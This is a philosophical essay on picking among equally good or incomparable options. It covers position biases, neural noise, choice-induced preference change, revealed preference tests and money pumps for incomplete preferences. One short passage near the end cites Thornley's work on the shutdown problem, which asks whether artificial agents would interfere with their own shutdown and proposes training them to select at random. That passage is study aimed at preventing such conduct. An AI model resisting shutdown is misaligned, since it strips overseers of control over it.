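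A reason like this would explain why the same person might toss a coin for dinner but not for a career. But people can't always act on it. If choosing requires a preference, as Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser hold, the parents can't choose a name just by seeing that they ought to. They can take time to form a preference and try the names out on friends. If they still have no preference when the registrar needs an answer, they will have to pick.

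### Decisions that change the person who makes them

Careers can also be hard to decide between because they change the standards by which a person judges them. This is central to what Ullmann-Margalit calls opting. The person who opts knows that the decision is momentous and that she has a real choice. Both kinds of awareness matter. A convert changes his life just as much, but feels that he has no alternative. Someone who drifts makes one small decision after another and sees only later where they were leading. (Chang's drifters may know perfectly well that the decision is a big one, but don't commit themselves.)

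According to theories of rational choice, people should do what best satisfies their present desires, given their present beliefs. Someone who opts will end up with different desires and beliefs, and can't know beforehand what they will be like. However carefully she decides, she may later judge her life by standards that she couldn't have taken into account.

This problem can arise even without a preference gap. A young woman who firmly prefers the piano to mathematics faces it too, because her preference may not last after she decides. Picking wouldn't help her, since she already has a preference and her difficulty is knowing how far to trust it.

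Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but suggests making the decision smaller. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before she emigrates. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) includes this kind of reduction among the devices people use to cope with such decisions. The graduate could ask the bank for a summer placement. She would learn more from that than from tossing a coin, and both careers would stay open. But people can also drift this way, through a series of small commitments that lock them into a career they never decided on.

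"Picking and Choosing" ends with the more radical suggestion that picking may underlie who we are. One argument for this starts from the fact that a person's reasons depend partly on what she values. If nothing favoured her most basic values over their rivals when she adopted them, then all the choices she has since made based on those values rest on a pick.

Stone replies that such decisions are cases of judging. A pianist who feels drawn to the piano, and trusts the feeling, is trying to find the life she would have most reason to lead if she knew more. She would not regard a coin toss as a substitute, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on anything about her. "Judging" describes what most people are trying to do more accurately than "picking" does. Whether they can succeed depends on which account of hard choices is right. If one life is better, as the epistemic view holds, her feeling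 may reflect that. If Raz is right, there may be no further reason for it to reflect, and her feeling settles the matter much as a stiff shoulder settles which can a shopper takes.

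## Are human picks arbitrary, and do they create preferences?

In the shopper example, the stiff shoulder that determines which can the shopper takes is hypothetical. Psychologists have looked for actual causes of such picks, and the easiest to find is an option's position.

### Position

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses the best-known example. Researchers posing as consumer surveyors in a shopping mall asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the far-right pair over the far-left pair by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people offered all sorts of other explanations, and virtually everyone denied that position had influenced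 them when asked about it directly.

The passers-by thought the pairs differed and were trying to find the best one, so this isn't a clean case of picking. If the right-hand pair came to seem better made only because of its position, they still preferred it and chose it. A shopper who knows that the cans are alike provides a better test.

*Choices from Identical Options* (Christenfeld, 1995) found that when a supermarket displayed a product in four rows, 71 per cent of purchases came from the middle two, compared with about half if shoppers had no bias. In a men's room at a California beach, the middle two of four identical stalls got 60 per cent of the use. The bias was smaller in experiments described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, where people took the central item of five about 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. People also chose the middle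 pair most often when researchers pinned five identical pairs of white socks one above another on a board.

The favoured position varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports two field studies in which people tended to choose items on the right, as they had with the stockings. Bar-Hillel's review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, finds that the first and last dishes on a menu and the first name on a ballot have an advantage, while people guessing on multiple-choice tests favour the middle answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, researchers had previously assumed that these guesses were random.

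Bar-Hillel thinks some of these effects are sensible. The middle of a shelf may be the easiest place to reach, and a shopper who takes a can from there to save effort has a small reason for doing so. A similar reason is harder to find for favouring the middle pair of socks on a board. Position there seems to be a cause of the pick but not a reason for it, like the stiff shoulder. The percentages also describe groups, so 71 per cent could mean that every shopper leans slightly towards the middle, or that some always go there and others have no leaning.

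### Noise in the brain

Position explains only part of what people pick. If the two middle rows in Christenfeld's supermarket sold equally well, someone who knew about the bias would still correctly guess which row a shopper picked from only a little over a third of the time. Random brain activity might explain some of the rest.

The evidence for this comes from the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that electrodes at the top of the head record before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues found that it begins before people report having decided to move. Such studies asked people to move a hand for no particular reason, so the decisions they recorded were all picks. Yet many took the finding to show that the brain decides unconsciously and that the experience of deciding comes too late to matter.

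Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared picks with decisions that had consequences in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time and asked them to press a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, the key determined which charity would get 1,000 dollars. In others, each charity got 500 dollars whichever key the person pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of block.

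When the money depended on their selections, people took 2.33 seconds on average to choose between two charities, and longer if they had earlier rated the two similarly. Their selections agreed with those ratings 91 per cent of the time. When nothing depended on their selections, they took about a second however similar the ratings were, and agreement fell to 52 per cent, roughly the level expected by chance. In that case, they seem hardly to have compared the charities. Lamport's ass avoids getting stuck in the same way, by walking left without comparing the distances.

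A clear readiness potential came before the picks, but it was absent or too weak to detect before the decisions about real money. The voltage fell significantly during the last second before a pick in 14 of the 18 people, but in only 5 before a decision about real money. The picks were also much faster, so the researchers compared each person's slower picks with their faster decisions. This cut the difference in average time to about a quarter of a second, and the contrast in the recordings remained. The evidence that the readiness potential was *entirely* absent before real decisions is weaker, because the main analysis was inconclusive and a second one, which measured the voltage against a different baseline, gave only moderate support.

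Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with a model that keeps a running total for each key. Each total adds up whatever favours its key, plus random fluctuations, and the first to reach a threshold triggers the movement. When the money is real, the better-liked charity's total climbs much faster. In a pick, the two totals climb at almost the same rate, so the fluctuations largely determine which one reaches the threshold first, and when.

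The model also explains the readiness potential, using an idea from earlier work by Schurger and colleagues. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. This includes only the occasions when the fluctuations happened to reach the threshold, so the average slopes towards the threshold, and the start of the slope need not be a decision.

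If this is right, al-Ghazali's power to distinguish like from like is amplified noise, at least for key presses. But the experiment shows only that the noise model is compatible with recordings from 18 people. The picks also differed from the other decisions in two ways, since people had nothing to guide them and nothing at stake. The prisoner facing two unmarked doors has nothing to guide him but a great deal at stake. The closest case in the experiment was a decision about real money between two charities the person had rated similarly, and the researchers found no clear readiness potential there either. So he may not pick a door by the same brain process that produced the idle key presses.

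### Different answers to the same question

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that many people who faced the same pair of options several times gave different answers on purpose. This suggests that noise does not settle every pick.

Eighty students in Los Angeles decided between pairs of lotteries, and each was paid for one round drawn at random. One lottery was clearly better than the other in the easy questions but not in the hard ones. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three sides of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 tokens on two sides and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

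In the first part of the experiment, each question appeared several times, mixed in with the others and without warning, and 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Their preferences might have drifted between repetitions. Preferences can drift even within a single session. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that people who saw the same two snacks twice were less likely to choose the same one again if more trials had passed.

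Agranov and Ortoleva then asked the students some of the questions three times in a row and told them they were doing so. Even so, 71 per cent gave different answers to the same question at least once, which drift can't easily explain. Almost all the switching was on the hard questions. On the example above, 48 per cent switched, and in a separate test of one question with stakes ten times higher, half did.

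Seventy-nine per cent of the students who switched when the repeats came in a row said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. The explanations people gave for liking their stockings give reason to distrust such reports. But in one of the scattered repeats, students could also pay a token to have a computer toss a coin to decide which lottery they got, and 29 per cent did this at least once.

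Someone indifferent between the lotteries would have no reason to pay, because she could take either one for nothing. Paying makes sense if she prefers the mixture to both. The graduate might have such a preference. Each of her two jobs totals only 4.4 on its less favourable weighting, while a coin toss between them has an expected total of 5 on both weightings. If she is cautious and judges each option by its worst total, she prefers the toss to either job and would give up a little to have it. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this kind, in which an agent has several ways of valuing money and evaluates each lottery by the one least favourable to it.

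On this reading, students who switched were choosing a mixture and varying their answers to produce it, rather than picking an answer each time. This makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour, because the students' inconsistent selections came from a preference, while the shopper who consistently takes the left-hand can every week has none.

Not everyone accepts that most switching is deliberate. Four per cent of the students paid for the coin in a question where one lottery was better whatever their attitude to risk, and paying there looks like a mistake. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations and concluded that most mixing reflects random variation in what people select. Incomplete preferences and a taste for hedging each explained only a small share.

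A later experiment is harder to explain by noise alone. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, one option stayed fixed while the other varied down a list, and people could randomise at every step. Most people randomised in most of the questions, over ranges of value that the paper calls "very large". This works like a sweetening test with many steps, and it rules out indifference. But people with either a preference gap or a taste for hedging could keep randomising through many improvements to one option, so the width of the range doesn't show which of them people had.

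### Does selecting something make people like it more?

Chang holds that committing to an option can create a reason for it. Psychologists have tested the related claim that selecting an option makes people like it more.

The standard test is the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two of them, often two they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise and that of the rejected item tends to fall. Psychologists have studied this effect for more than sixty years (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with their actions. Someone who turned down a toaster can relieve that discomfort by deciding she never much wanted it.

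Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that ratings would spread apart in this design even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a hundred people each give two art prints the same rating, but the ratings are imprecise. Fifty people actually like the first print one point more, and the other fifty like the second one point more. Each person chooses the print they like better. If the second ratings are accurate, every chosen print will be rated one point above the rejected one. This spread could be mistaken for an effect of choosing, but it comes from preferences that people already had and the first ratings missed.

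To test this, they asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking. The prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places, so the choice could not have caused that movement.

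So most of the apparent effect came from the design, though it is less clear that all of it did. The two groups differed by 0.45 places, which was not statistically significant, but with only forty people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the figures puts the true effect between slightly negative and nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's argument is false as stated, though part of it can be saved. The old experiments are still flawed, because the results from the group that decided last show the problem without relying on the theorem.

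### Blind choice

One way round the problem is to prevent existing preferences from guiding the selection. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people rate holiday destinations and then told them they were taking part in a test of subliminal decision making. They had to select one of two destinations whose names would supposedly flash up side by side for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed only strings of meaningless symbols, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences* explains. The researchers then told people which destination they had selected and asked them to rate the destinations again.

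People's ratings shifted after these blind selections, but not when a computer chose for them. Because people had no information to base their selections on, the selections couldn't have revealed an existing preference. The shift was much smaller than the one that usually follows an ordinary choice, which fits Chen and Risen's claim that the older design exaggerated the shift.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a pick creates a preference, but its participants, unlike the shopper, didn't know they were picking. They believed that some part of them had seen the names and responded. Someone who learns that she "selected" Greece may conclude that she must have wanted to go there, and so raise her rating. The shopper knows she took her can arbitrarily, so her pick gives her no such evidence about herself.

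Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then misled some of them about which face they had selected. When the same pair came up again, these people were more likely to select the face they had originally rejected, and they later rated it as more attractive. An existing preference would have favored the face they first selected, so Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't apply. But the deception gave them false evidence about what they liked. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues also point out that failing to notice a swapped choice is at odds with ordinary experience of making decisions.

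### How strong is the evidence?

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that had corrected for the flaw in Brehm's design. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no sign that publication bias could explain it. The effect is modest but real, and it lies within the range that Chen and Risen's own study left open. Results still conflict between individual studies. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, for example, reports no change in an experiment that required participants to compare the items directly.

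The effect can also last. Sharot (2012) and her co-authors asked people to choose hypothetically between holiday destinations, then had them rate the destinations again immediately and about three years later. Ratings of the selected destinations had risen both times, but only when people had made the decision themselves. The sample was only 39 students, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, so the three-year result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

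The cause of the effect is less clear. If it is dissonance, picking should do little to change preferences, because someone who took one of two identical cans has nothing to regret. In another classic test of dissonance theory, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel free to refuse should change their minds more. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* discusses a recent failed replication of that test across many laboratories, though it suggests that the methods might be to blame. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports preferences of this sort in infants too young to talk, who are unlikely to be justifying their decisions to themselves.

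Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that much of the change may happen during deliberation, before the person chooses. In their example, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. When she has to decide between them, taste doesn't help, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. Afterwards she rates the orange higher because health is still on her mind. They tested models of this process against data from 457 people who rated snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. They accept that noise produces some of the change, but cite an earlier analysis showing that ratings made after a decision contain more information about it than ratings made before, which wouldn't be the case if noise were the whole explanation.

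This account fits the graduate better than the shopper. Ratings spread further when each option is better in a different respect, as with jobs in banking and art, and a person who thinks hard about two such jobs can find many new considerations. But then her deliberation changes her preference, and she may end up choosing rather than picking. If she tossed a coin or picked quickly, she would do little of the deliberation that could change her preference.

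Picks may lead to preferences without any deliberation. In *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*, people learned, without reward, to respond to some items when a cue appeared. They later favoured those items over others, with odds about 1.25 times higher than otherwise, which would turn an even split into roughly 56 to 44. The effect was still present after three months in one of the two groups but had gone within a month in the other. People weren't selecting anything during the training, but the result suggests that repeatedly reaching for the left-hand can might make a shopper slightly fonder of it.

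The evidence that choosing strengthens preferences is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that picking creates them is weak, because it comes mostly from experiments in which people were mistaken about what they had done or were not selecting at all. A better experiment would let people knowingly pick one of two identical mugs, then offer them a few cents to swap it for the other. A computer would assign mugs to a comparison group, since people often grow attached to things merely by owning them. If the people who picked were more reluctant to swap than the comparison group, the pick itself would have created a preference.

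## When does a pattern of picks amount to a hidden preference?

The shopper takes the left-hand can every week, even if picking it never makes her like it more. An observer who knew only what she took might conclude that she prefers that can. Whether the observer would be wrong depends on what "preference" means, and people who study choice use the word in two ways.

### Reliable choice or attitude

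"Preference" can mean a disposition to reliably choose one option over another. Elliott Thornley uses the word this way in *The Shutdown Problem*, so on his usage an agent that would sometimes choose x and sometimes y lacks a preference between them. "Preference" can also mean an attitude, such as liking one option more or judging it better, that is supposed to explain the choice.

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, models both what an agent chooses and what she likes, calling these her behavioural and cognitive preferences. The only link he assumes between them is that an agent who likes x strictly more than y will choose x over y, though he mentions addiction as a possible exception. This link doesn't constrain her choice when she likes neither option more, so she may reliably choose one of two things that she likes equally.

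Mistaking a pick for a preference can do harm. In an example adapted from Danan, a council must build either a park or a library and asks two residents which they want. Anna wants the park. Ben doesn't mind, but he ticked "library" because he had to tick something. If the council reads his tick as a preference, it will see a conflict between them, when in fact the park would please Anna and leave Ben no worse off.

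### The footnote on revealed preference

The example of the shopper who habitually takes the left-hand can comes from a footnote in "Picking and Choosing" that argues against the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. As Pettigrew reports the argument, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser think that such habits, which come from indifference, are so common and so sensible that they refute the theory. The shopper would not have needed the habit if she had preferred some cans to others.

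This is a good argument against the view that reliable choice always shows a liking, but not against Thornley, who defines preference as reliable choice and makes no claim about liking. Even on his definition, though, whether the shopper has a preference depends on how we describe her options. She has a preference about positions, because she reliably takes the left-hand can, but none about particular cans, because the can on the left this week may be on the right next week.

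Some Austrian-school economists hold the view that the footnote attacks. Murray Rothbard wrote that "every choice signifies a definite preference", and that someone really indifferent between two alternatives could not choose between them. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) answers him much as Averroes answered al-Ghazali. It argues that a mother who loves her two drowning sons equally, and has time to save only one, acts because she prefers saving one to losing both.

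Rothbard's view also creates a problem for economics. The law of diminishing marginal utility is about units of the same good, and Robert Nozick objected that without indifference economists can't say what makes two pounds of butter units of the same good. Walter Block answered that the pounds are interchangeable until the owner decides to sell one, after which there are two goods, the butter he sells and the butter he keeps. *Choice and Indifference* argues that this answer is unconvincing because the owner has learned nothing new about the butter and can do the same things with every pound.

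According to the article, an action shows only that the agent regards what she took as "no worse than" what she left. This holds even for an agent with a preference gap, as long as "no worse than" means only that she didn't prefer what she left. An observer therefore learns very little from a single selection and has to see what she would take from other menus to learn more.

### Three ways to break the same tie

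Imagine three graduates with the same attitudes. Each prefers the better-paid banking job (A+) to the original one (A), and each has a gap between the artist's job (B) and either banking job. Each first discards any offer that is worse than another on her desk, then picks from the rest by her own rule. The first takes whichever offer comes highest on a list she has written: A+, then B, then A. The second takes the leftmost offer on her desk. The third tosses a coin.

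| Offers | Fixed list | Position | Coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A and B | B | whichever is further left | A or B |
| A+ and B | A+ | whichever is further left | A+ or B |
| A, A+ and B | A+ | A+ or B, whichever is further left | A+ or B |

The first graduate selects exactly as she would if she ranked the jobs A+, B, A. An observer can't tell her from someone whose preferences have no gaps, however often he offers her these jobs and in whatever combination. The sweetening test doesn't help him either. She takes B over A and A+ over B, but someone who slightly preferred B to A would do the same if the raise were large enough to outweigh that preference.

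Her list is a completion of her preferences, meaning that it keeps the one she has, for A+ over A, and adds the two that are missing. Strict preferences form a partial order if they are transitive and never rank an option above itself. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to an order that ranks any two options, so such preferences always have a completion.

With finitely many options, we can prove this by building the list from the top down. We start with an option to which the agent prefers no other. There must be one, since otherwise she could keep moving to an option she preferred until she returned to one she had already left. We then repeat this step with the remaining options until none are left. Nothing she prefers to an option can end up below it, because when we add an option to the list, she prefers none of the remaining ones to it. For infinitely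 many options, the usual proof relies on the axiom of choice.

The completion in the theorem need not be unique. These graduates' preferences have three: A+, B, A; A+, A, B; and B, A+, A. Someone who follows the second always goes into banking when she can, and someone who follows the third always goes into art. An observer would conclude that they disagree about the two careers, although their attitudes are the same.

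A fixed list doesn't always hide a gap in preferences. Suppose a graduate discards dominated offers and then chooses by the list A, B, A+. She takes A over B and B over A+, but she takes A+ over A because A is then dominated. No ranking could produce these three selections, since they form a cycle. Of the six possible lists, only this one reveals the gap. Each of the other five produces the same selections as one of the three completions.

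The position rule is easier to detect. If the bank's letter always lies to the left of the studio's, the second graduate takes banking every time and seems to prefer it. But if someone shuffles the letters, she takes banking only when its letter is on the left, which shows that she selects by position and not by job. Improving the banking offer as well then shows whether she is indifferent between the jobs or has a gap. If she were indifferent, she would take the improved offer wherever its letter lay, whereas with a gap she would keep taking the offer on the left.

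An observer who shuffles the options to test for a hidden preference has to vary the feature that guides the picks. Suppose someone takes the job offer from whichever employer comes first in the alphabet. Rearranging the offer letters on her desk won't change her pick, so she will seem to be ranking the jobs themselves until an employer's name change alters the order. If her picks do follow position, shuffling still can't show that position doesn't matter to her, since she may be choosing whichever letter is easiest to reach.

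### Counting selections

The third graduate's coin leaves a different kind of evidence, because her selections vary even when the offers stay the same. Suppose an observer could watch her make each decision 100 times, and she remembered none of the earlier occasions. The invented figures below show how often she would take banking over the artist's job as its pay score rises, alongside results for two other people. The first column of results is for someone who gives pay exactly half the weight, so that the original jobs tie. The second is for the graduate with the coin, who can say only that pay deserves between 40 and 60 per cent. The third is for someone who has no gap at any moment, but whose weight on pay drifts at random between 40 and 60 per cent.

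| Banking's pay score | Indifferent at first | Gap and a fair coin | Drifting preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 100 | 50 | 69 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 86 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In all three cases, her picks start out evenly split. If she is indifferent, the first improvement to banking ends the even split. If she has a preference gap, the split stays even until banking is better on every weighting she allows. If her preference drifts, banking's share of her picks rises steadily.

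A very small improvement is best for detecting indifference, because even one extra cent should turn an even split into picking the improved option every time. But it hardly helps to distinguish a gap from a drifting preference. If banking's pay score rose from 8 to 8.1, a person whose weight drifts would pick banking about 52 times in 100, and someone tossing a fair coin could easily do the same. To tell those two apart, the observer needs a larger improvement, though not one large enough to close the gap.

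In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) consider someone who takes x over y 99 times in 100. She might be indifferent and break ties very unevenly, but they find it more plausible that she prefers x and occasionally slips or changes her mood. Adding a cent to y would help test this, since she would then take y every time if she were indifferent. If she still takes x 99 times in 100, either she prefers x or she has a gap in her preferences and a lopsided tie-breaking rule, and the count doesn't show which.

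Nobody can select a first career 100 times, so an observer might ask 100 graduates once each, but the combined results can mislead. Suppose that 50 of them firmly prefer banking and 50 firmly prefer art. The split is even, and it stays even when the bank offers a little more. One person with a gap in their preferences could produce the same results over 100 choices, but none of these graduates has such a gap.

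### Inferring indifference and indecision from choices

Danan works out when an observer can recover a person's tastes from her behaviour. He formalises Savage's idea that a small bonus will reverse a person's selection between things she likes equally.

In a version of Danan's example, a woman always takes whichever bag holds more fruit and, if two bags hold the same amount, the one with more apples. Her tastes might match her behaviour exactly, she might like all bags equally and use this rule to break ties, or she might care only about the total and use apples to break ties. Danan rules out the first two possibilities with two assumptions, leaving only the third. One is that her tastes are continuous, so that if she strictly likes one bag more, she still does after a small enough change to either. The other is that she is never fully satisfied, so that for any bag there is a slightly different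 one she would like more. An observer can detect the tie from a sudden switch in her choices. She takes three kilos of apples and two of oranges over two of apples and three of oranges, but she switches if someone adds a single orange segment to the second bag.

Danan's result assumes that tastes are complete. When they aren't, his method can find preferences that don't exist. Suppose a graduate's preferences between art and banking are incomplete, and she goes into art unless she positively prefers the bank's offer. A small raise from the bank doesn't change her choice, so the method counts her as strictly preferring art. Her twin has the same attitudes but goes into banking unless she positively prefers art, and the method counts her as strictly preferring banking.

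Danan accepts that no real bonus is infinitely small, and says that experimenters seldom use the method. They more often offer to let people randomise or have someone else decide, and treat accepting the offer as a sign of indifference. Danan points out that an indifferent person need not accept.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, drop the assumption of completeness. By their test, as Ok and Tserenjigmid explain it, a person is indifferent between two options only if she compares them in the same way with every other option. The graduate with the coin prefers A+ to A but not to B, so she isn't indifferent between A and B.

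To apply the test, an observer needs to know every offer she is willing to take from a menu, not just the one she took. Under the standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, if she is willing to take A when B is available, then A must be acceptable in every menu that contains A and where B is acceptable. She breaks this rule because A is acceptable beside B, but when A+ is added, B remains acceptable and A does not. Eliaz and Ok replace the rule with a weaker one, under which A must be acceptable in a menu only if, for each acceptable offer in that menu, she has been willing to take A from some menu containing that offer. She is never willing to take A when A+ is available, so she satisfies the weaker rule.

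The test depends on which options the observer offers. If they never include A+ or anything else that would separate the two jobs, A and B will seem to tie. The test also fails for the graduate with the list, who is willing to take only one offer from each menu and so follows both the stronger and the weaker rule.

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the idea to how often a person chooses each option, counting an option as acceptable if the person takes it at least occasionally. They stress that a person can pass their tests without being indifferent or indecisive. For example, a careless person who occasionally takes each option from every menu would pass as indifferent between all of them.

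They also consider people who experiment. Suppose a diner likes curry best, noodles next and soup least, but on one visit in ten orders her second favourite of the dishes available. She sometimes orders soup when the restaurant has only one of the other dishes, but never when it has all three. This pattern reveals a preference, because someone with no preference between soup and either of the other dishes would sometimes order soup from the full menu too.

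Other tastes for variety are harder to detect. A person may prefer noodles today because she had curry yesterday, so she isn't facing the same decision twice. And a taste for hedging, like that of the students who paid for a computer to toss a coin, can look just like a gap in preferences.

Repetition can also change how people decide. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) had people choose repeatedly from the same menus of lotteries, without feedback, to test two explanations of their choices. One is that people learn to act more consistently on strict preferences. The other is that they were indifferent between some of the lotteries, so their varying answers were consistent all along.

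### Letting people take several options, or none

Gerasimou designed an experiment to observe willingness directly. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes the design. The six options were each a pair of £10 gift cards from shops and cafés. The 282 participants saw 50 menus of these options and could select as many from each menu as they liked. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the menus at random, and each person took home one option from it.

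The payments gave people a reason to be honest. Someone who had selected only some of the options kept all of the task's cash if she now took one of them, but lost part of it if she took something else. If she had selected everything on the menu, she got a random item from it. Selecting everything was therefore harmless for someone indifferent between all the options but risky for anyone else.

Half the participants had to select at least one option. The others could put off the decision, at a small cost, by selecting "I'm not choosing now". This design allows for two kinds of people with gaps in their preferences. One kind selects every undominated option, so an observer has to tell ties from gaps by looking at how the options compare with others, as Eliaz and Ok propose. The other kind selects an option only if it is optimal and otherwise puts off the decision. She selects both of two tied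 options but neither of two that she can't rank, so her delays show where the gaps are.

Gerasimou then looked for the rule and preferences that best matched each person's 50 decisions. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2026) gives the most recent figures: complete preferences best explain 33 per cent of participants, and incomplete ones 22 per cent. Many of the people with incomplete preferences seemed to have both ties and gaps. This is good evidence that the distinction can show up in behaviour, even in choices as ordinary as those between gift cards. But none of the models fits the other 45 per cent well, and a good fit shows only that a person decided *as if* she had those preferences.

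Delay is also ambiguous, because people may put off a decision when no option is good enough or when there is too much to take in. And people who can't compare the options don't always delay. When they don't, they can look exactly like people who are indifferent. The earlier version of the study notes that someone who can't compare the options may pay to postpone the decision if it seems important to her, but may otherwise select all of them and let chance settle it.

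A similar problem arises outside the laboratory. The study suggests that an online shop could learn from a customer who orders several products and returns all but one. If she orders two jackets, she was presumably willing to take either, but she may have ordered both to find out which fit better.

### Does a fixed list create a preference?

None of these methods can find a gap in the first graduate's preferences, because following her list leads to the same choices as a complete ranking would. Thornley defines preference as reliable choice, and on that definition she has no gaps for the methods to miss. She reliably takes the artist's job over the original banking job, so she prefers it, and she acquired that preference when she wrote the list. An agent might also come to behave this way without a list, through trammelling, in which avoiding losses across a series of decisions leads it to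 act as if it had a preference where it has a gap.

If a preference is an attitude, a person's picks can follow a pattern without revealing a preference. Suppose someone arbitrarily puts B above A on a list, then takes B over A because B is higher. The list changed what she does without changing what she likes, and she would truthfully explain her picks by citing the list and its arbitrary order.

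This difference doesn't affect which job she takes, but it could affect other decisions. Suppose a friend offers to swap her list for one that puts A above B. If she liked the artist's job more, she would refuse, but if the list is only a tie-breaker, she has no reason to mind. A defender of the behavioural definition can reply that accepting or refusing the swap is another selection, and that she could have a rule for that too. If her rules covered every decision, including decisions about the rules, her behaviour would no longer show whether she had a preference or only a tie-breaker. Her reasons would still differ between the two cases, but an observer would have to learn about them in some other way, perhaps by asking her.

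Which definition to use depends on the purpose. If the aim is to predict which job she will take or which trades she will accept, it doesn't matter whether she follows a list or her tastes. Thornley wants to predict whether artificial agents will interfere with their own shutdown, so it makes sense for him to define preference as reliable choice. By that definition, an agent that followed a fixed list would have the preferences he wants it to lack, which is why his proposal trains agents to select at random.

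Her attitude matters more for judging whether she would be better off with one job than the other. Her list is poor evidence of that attitude, because she could have written A+, A, B with the same attitudes. A careers adviser who saw that she always took the artist's job over the original banking job might go to some trouble to move her from the bank to the studio, and she would be no happier than if he had left her where she was.

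## Can a series of picks leave an agent worse off, and does preventing that close its gaps?

The graduate loses nothing by picking once between the better-paid banking job (A+) and the artist's job (B), but she can lose by picking twice. Suppose she holds the bank's improved offer, and the studio will hire her only if she turns it down. If she does, the bank will repeat its original, lower offer (A), and she can take that or stay with the studio. She has a preference gap between B and each banking job, so she may pick both times. If she tosses a fair coin each time, she ends with A+ half the time, and with B and A a quarter of the time each. When she ends with A, she has the job she could have had at the start, for 500 dollars a month less.

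This is a money pump for incomplete preferences, an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems fine on its own.

If only the bank worsens its offer, her loss has a limit. On the scores used earlier, repeated swaps can lower banking's pay score from 9 to 6. Below 6, the artist's job is better on every weighting she allows, so she won't leave it for banking. But if the studio worsens its offer in turn, the swaps can continue.

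Someone with circular preferences, who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, prefers to make every trade in the series that ruins her. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls that kind of pump forcing. The graduate's pump is non-forcing, because her preferences allow her either to end with A or to avoid it.

### Irrational or unlucky?

If both tosses go the wrong way, the graduate has made a mistake by tossing a coin the second time. Once she had given up A+, she could have avoided A by staying with the studio. She didn't prefer A to the studio job, so she could have avoided the loss without giving up anything she preferred. She would be merely unlucky if she had forgotten the first offer by the time the bank came back.

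Gustafsson thinks the gap itself is at fault. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. When the bank comes back, the graduate can no longer get A+. She faces the same choice between A and B as she would with no history, and with a gap between them she may take either. Each step was permissible, yet together they cost her 500 dollars a month for nothing, so he blames her preferences.

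Chang disagrees about the second step. She thinks that when options are on a par, earlier selections can limit what a person may rationally select later. After giving up A+ for B, the graduate could not rationally give up B for A.

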